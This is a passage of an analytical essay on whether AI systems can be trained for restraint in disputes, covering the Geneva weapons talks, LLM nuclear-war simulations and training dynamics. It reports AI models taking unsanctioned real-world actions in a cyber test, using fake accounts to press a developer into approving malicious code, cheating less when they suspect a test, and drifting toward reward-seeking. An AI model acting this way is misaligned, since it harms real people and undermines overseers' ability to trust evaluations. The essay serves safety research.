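This is much easier for commercial systems than for military ones. Regulators can test a model that anyone can buy by running the same negotiation many times and comparing its behaviour with what the developer promised. They would still have to allow for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and for customers who change its instructions afterwards. With military systems, a state will not let a rival probe how its weapons respond to threats, because the inspection could reveal how to defeat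 them.

States have had trouble agreeing even to negotiate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

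Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the week. He works for an advocacy group, Lex International, whose founder criticised the outcome. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. The states now have a mandate to draft an instrument but have yet to settle its legal status.

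The talks concerned weapons and human control over them, and they broke down well before anyone reached the problem of checking compliance. Still, they fit part of the critics' case. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States, both leading developers of AI weapons, want fewer restrictions, and under consensus rules the states that least want limits decide how strict the limits are. The majority also gained very little by repeatedly weakening its own text, as the deterrence model would predict.

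Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to pursue rules elsewhere. A treaty among willing states would avoid the veto but bind only its members. If it covered how AI systems bargain, any outsider could tell from the membership list which systems to press for concessions. Members could protect themselves by promising restraint only toward one another, but their disputes with non-members would be no safer than before.

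## Whether shaping these dispositions now deserves priority

A standard requiring restraint would be of little use if developers could not train for it. Even if they can, the work competes for people and money with other ways of preventing AI catastrophes, above all alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. How much priority it deserves depends on whether training can produce a lasting disposition and how often that disposition would change the outcome of a dispute.

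### Language models in simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes early experiments in which language models ran imaginary countries and explained their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences, explained one full nuclear attack by writing "I just want to have peace in the world". Claude 2.0, in one of its turns, planned to continue "prudent diplomacy" and avoid escalation. These are selected examples from models that differed in many ways, so they are only weak evidence that training on preferences makes a difference.

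*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed test of three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Every pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had acted knew this was an accident.

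Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games, and strategic nuclear attack was threatened in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated already extreme moves by GPT-5.2. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating move any model made was returning to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions.

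The setting probably discouraged concessions. Some leaders in Payne's scenarios were told that their opportunity might not come again, and others would have put alliances at risk by backing down. Agents have been more flexible in other settings. Those in the negotiation competition often reached deals, and some in Anthropic's turf war backed down and apologised. A model that never concedes as the leader of a nuclear power may still be willing to compromise in other disputes, such as how to split server time.

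The three models behaved very differently, especially when a scenario set a deadline. The wins in this table leave out the games that models played against their own copies:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

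GPT-5.2 came closest to having a conflict-averse disposition. When there was no deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against another model. Its opponents found its restraint very believable, and Payne concludes that they escalated because they trusted it not to respond, as critics of accommodation would expect. Against its own copy, however, GPT-5.2 played the only game of the 21 in which neither side used nuclear weapons. That game lasted 40 turns, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh.

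Firmness did not work well either. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included alerts, demonstrations and anything more severe. The few threats that deterred the opponent mostly came from a side that had already shown it would follow through. So the games support the spiral model on the dangers of threats and the deterrence model on the dangers of restraint, but they favour neither threats nor restraint as a general policy.

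In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. A disposition that invites pressure and then fails under it can be more dangerous than consistent firmness. Yielding about half the time was similarly harmful in the earlier model of threats.

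Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. He cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of its scenario, and four open-ended games are a small sample. But an earlier study he describes, of nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, found similar differences between older models from the same companies. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, with disastrous results for themselves, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents. This makes it more likely that the differences are real and result from something in how each company builds its models.

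### Training a general trait

No developer can train a system on every kind of crisis it might meet, so restraint has to carry over from training to new cases. Earlier research found that narrow training in bad behaviour can make a model misbehave much more widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports that OpenAI tested whether training in good behaviour also spreads. OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that tested for truthfulness, humility about what one knows, openness to correction, transparent reasoning, fairness and concern for human well-being, and mixed a small amount of this material into a much broader training run. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high score).

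This is encouraging for efforts to train restraint, though of the traits OpenAI chose, only fairness has much to do with bargaining. A model is also under little pressure in a conversation about medicine compared with when a rival is about to lock it out. The earlier experiments on risk aversion required models to generalise to astronomical stakes, which is harder, and had only partial success.

Developers also publish documents that describe the conduct they want. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, and calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The reasoning resembles the argument for accommodation. A model that mistakes reality for a test may do irreversible harm, which is far worse than the very little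 it loses by treating a test as real. But no rival gains by exploiting this kind of caution, so the main objection to yielding does not apply.

Claude Mythos 5 did not behave this way in a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

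Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. A model can therefore give the right answer about a dispute and still act against it, so asking a system when it would hold back is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

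### What later training does to a disposition

A developer trains a model in stages, so a disposition from an early stage has to survive the later ones. Those stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when it earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses what happens to traits that the reward never mentions, using an equation from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

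Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the level of the trait in an individual, w is how successfully that individual reproduces, and the bars stand for averages. In training, a model's responses take the place of individuals, and w is how strongly training reinforces each response.

Suppose half of a model's responses in disputes show restraint. Training reinforces them with an average weight of 0.95, against 1.05 for the others, because restrained responses win slightly less often. The covariance between restraint and weight is −0.025, so the share of restrained responses drops from 50 to 47.5 per cent in one step. If this relative disadvantage persists for 20 steps, the share falls, without anyone penalising restraint directly, to about 12 per cent.

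The paper's first experiment produced this kind of drift in a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended on the hidden quality of each action, not on an added trait that was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

This means a developer's choice of training tasks matters as much as any lesson in restraint. Games that one side must lose would gradually eliminate restraint. In tasks like the multi-issue negotiations described earlier, where friendlier agents earned more, restraint could spread without any special reward. The same reasoning supports the proposal by Macé and colleagues to replace win-or-lose games to avoid spite.

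A drawback of more varied training is that it may favour models that seek reward for its own sake. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. The intuition, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that training reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought in more circumstances, whereas reasoning that a model never uses in training may fade.

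On this account, a rule about when to yield to a catastrophic threat is unlikely to last, because almost nothing in ordinary training would use it. A broader habit, such as checking whether an action can be undone before taking it, would come up in coding, office work and negotiation. Developers who want restraint to last may do better to train the broad habit and rely on it to cover the rare disputes.

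A model that had learned to seek reward would be a particular problem, since it would show restraint only where it expected a grader to approve. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more reward-seeking. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, and the versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. The effect may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

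Early training could still have a lasting influence. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, where behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that rewards constrain a model's actions more tightly than its motives. Two models may make the same concession, one because it dislikes destruction and the other because it expects praise, and training would reward both equally. A developer may therefore be able to instil the better motive early on. But the same essay warns that later reinforcement learning may change the character a model acquires in early training.

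Researchers can't yet predict which of these effects will be stronger. Even for simple agents, the field lacks a principled account of how training history determines an agent's goals in new settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to develop one by putting agents through more than 100 different training sequences and observing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

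### Models that suspect a test

Developers could measure restraint directly by placing a model in simulated disputes before release, but the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour, which UK AISI calls evaluation awareness. In one test reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

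A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. According to cheema, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states. These tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Anthropic models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

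In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The findings, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task.

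Suppose, for example, that a model attacks first in 34 per cent of real disputes but in only 7 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96 per cent of a developer's simulations as tests, the developer will observe a rate of about 8 per cent, roughly a quarter of the real rate.

Tests can also overstate how aggressive a model would be in a real crisis. Mythos 5 behaved worse after deciding that the people it was dealing with were simulated. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks its conduct is being graded and a reason to be reckless if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and a simulated crisis can suggest both at once. Payne's models may have used nuclear weapons so freely partly because they thought the war was a game. His results could therefore overstate their aggression, just as a polite negotiation test could understate it.

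According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. If two well-equipped organisations can't settle that from their own data on computer network attacks, a regulator could hardly certify that a model is restrained in bargaining.

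More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four models, working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the exercise from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest counting bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. Developers can also monitor systems after release, but this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

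### Would capable systems solve the problem themselves?

Even a disposition that developers can instil and measure might be unnecessary. If a future AI system shares its overseers' goals and is better at strategy than they are, it should see that a ruinous fight would be a mistake. Clifton and colleagues address this objection in their 2022 series by asking when technical work aimed specifically at conflict adds to what general progress in alignment and capabilities would achieve.

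The technical question concerns only fights that an AI system's overseers would not endorse. If a government orders its system to fight and understands the consequences, the system is doing what it is for, and the remedy lies in the government's motives. An aligned system would seem to avoid unendorsed fights by definition, and much of the work that might prevent them, such as building better tools for understanding a model's internal workings, is alignment research.

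Clifton and colleagues reply that a system with the right goals can still end up in a conflict its overseers would have rejected. In one of their scenarios, developers lock in a design that cannot reveal private information safely or make credible commitments. The system may later understand why it is stuck but still be unable to escape. In another, AI systems unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they serve, who might then approve of a hard line they would once have refused. In the third, a catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to correct their systems, which go on acting on a mistaken idea of what the overseers wanted.

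Each scenario depends on something irreversible happening before a wiser system, or its overseers, can step in, so the reply applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. An aligned system that has time to think, and has not yet made any binding commitments, can probably improve on the bargaining habits its developers gave it. It might also be better than people at devising agreements that make conflict less destructive, although the Center on Long-Term Risk finds current models poor at this. The case for human work in advance is strongest for decisions that systems or their developers may make early and in a hurry, as in a commitment race.

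Clifton and colleagues tentatively favour two research directions, one of which fits this conclusion. It studies how AI systems ought to bargain, to keep aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions. A developer could train a system to avoid binding itself permanently until it has consulted its overseers. The system would lose the advantage of committing first, but it would give up much less than it would by habitually yielding.

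Misaligned systems need separate treatment because they have no reason to adopt the bargaining habits people would recommend. Such a system may at some point start "playing the training game", behaving well only because it understands what training rewards. After that, training may change its behavior without changing its goals. Clifton and colleagues suggest that fairly crude changes to the training data before that point could make the system less likely to acquire spiteful or risk-seeking goals.

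Shaping these dispositions requires developers to intervene early and the results to persist afterward. The "rich-get-richer" pattern is some reason to hope they will, though the drift toward reward-seeking is some reason for doubt. Unlike bargaining advice, preventing spite may make a misaligned system less dangerous to everyone even if alignment research fails, so this work becomes more valuable as that failure becomes more likely.

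### Comparison with other work

Suppose that some amount of alignment research would lower the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 0.1 percentage points. The same effort spent on dispositions helps only if several conditions hold. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody would otherwise have corrected the disposition that caused it. Trained restraint might then have a 20 per cent chance of surviving until the decisive dispute, and, if it survives, a 10 per cent chance of preventing the fight. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of such a conflict. The two kinds of work are then equally valuable only if a catastrophic conflict would be five times as bad as a takeover.

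The effort could also backfire. Suppose that, with probability b, the trained disposition raises the chance of conflict by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected benefit is then the original figure multiplied by 1 − 2b.

| Assumptions | Reduction in the chance of catastrophic conflict | How much worse than a takeover conflict must be |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.02 points | 5 times |
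| Restraint survives half the time | 0.05 points | 2 times |
| 30% chance of backfiring | 0.008 points | 12.5 times |
| 50% chance of backfiring | 0 | No ratio is enough |

All these figures are invented, and people who know the field could easily disagree about each of them by a factor of ten. The table is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. Doubling the chance of conflict would double the benefit, but raising b from zero to one half would eliminate it.

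Someone who puts alignment first can accept the whole calculation. If takeover and conflict would both end in human extinction, they are about equally bad, and none of the rows favours work on dispositions. Alignment research also reduces the risk of conflict, because overseers who can correct a system can also correct how it bargains. A system that faithfully represents people who care about suffering may attract threats to cause suffering, but that is a reason to add protections such as surrogate goals rather than to do less alignment research.

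People mainly concerned with preventing extreme suffering may reach a different answer, since they can regard some conflicts as far more than five times as bad as extinction. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that the case for their work is stronger for those who prioritize s-risks. They also say that they assume, rather than argue, that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to be worth studying. The series therefore cannot persuade a reader who doubts the scale of the problem, but it identifies where technical work would help if the problem is as large as its authors think.

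Work on dispositions is more neglected than alignment, which is some reason to prioritise it. Every large developer mentioned here works on alignment, as do several independent groups and a government institute, while much of the research on bargaining between AI systems comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk. In such a small field, a modest project can add a lot. Payne's paper has one author and covers only 21 games, yet it provides some of the most direct evidence on how current training approaches affect escalation. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because the hardest obstacles are whether a trait survives reinforcement learning and whether a model behaves the same way outside a test, and alignment researchers already study both for their own reasons. That leaves specialists mostly with bargaining theory, realistic simulations of disputes, and training data that does not reward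 destructiveness.

Unlike training, agreements between developers can discourage fights that governments or companies want, and can keep restrained systems from losing out to unrestrained ones. Partial adoption of restraint can cause fights, as in the earlier bargaining example, so the value of training systems to be restrained may depend on an agreement that does not yet exist. The talks in Geneva show how slowly negotiations over such agreements can move. Technical work could also help, because states and companies will not rely on a promise about how a system bargains until someone can check it.

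Dispositions that reduce conflict should not all get the same priority, because some are much more likely to backfire than others. A general habit of yielding is probably the most likely to backfire. GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to escalate, and more reliable restraint might have encouraged them further. Removing spite looks safer, since a system's principal lost little from it in the cluster example. A system that consults overseers before making a permanent commitment could lose some races to commit first, but it remains free to resist threats in the meantime.

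A deeper doubt is whether anyone can estimate b at all. Earlier examples showed that even plausible measures, such as more credible commitments and softer fallbacks, might make matters worse. Suppose a researcher can say only that b lies between 30 and 60 per cent. The expected effect then ranges from a reduction of 0.008 points to an increase of 0.004. The midpoint gives a small benefit, but the researcher may have no reason to prefer it to any other figure in the range. The effects also extend far beyond the first dispute, to rivals and technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

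This doubt applies to alignment research too, which could speed up the development of dangerous systems by making them more useful. It is also not a reason to leave dispositions alone, because ordinary training already shapes them. The three models in Payne's study differed sharply in their willingness to escalate, and there is no sign that their developers intended those differences for a nuclear crisis.

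Measurement is easier to justify than a large training programme, because a mistaken measurement is easier to correct than a mistaken disposition in millions of deployed agents. A developer could test versions of a model from before, during and after reinforcement learning on the same disputes, with and without a deadline, against both frightened and greedy opponents. The disputes would have to look like ordinary work, such as two agents competing for the same server. The results would show how much restraint survives training and how often it provokes the demands it is meant to avoid, which are two of the numbers that matter most to the comparison.
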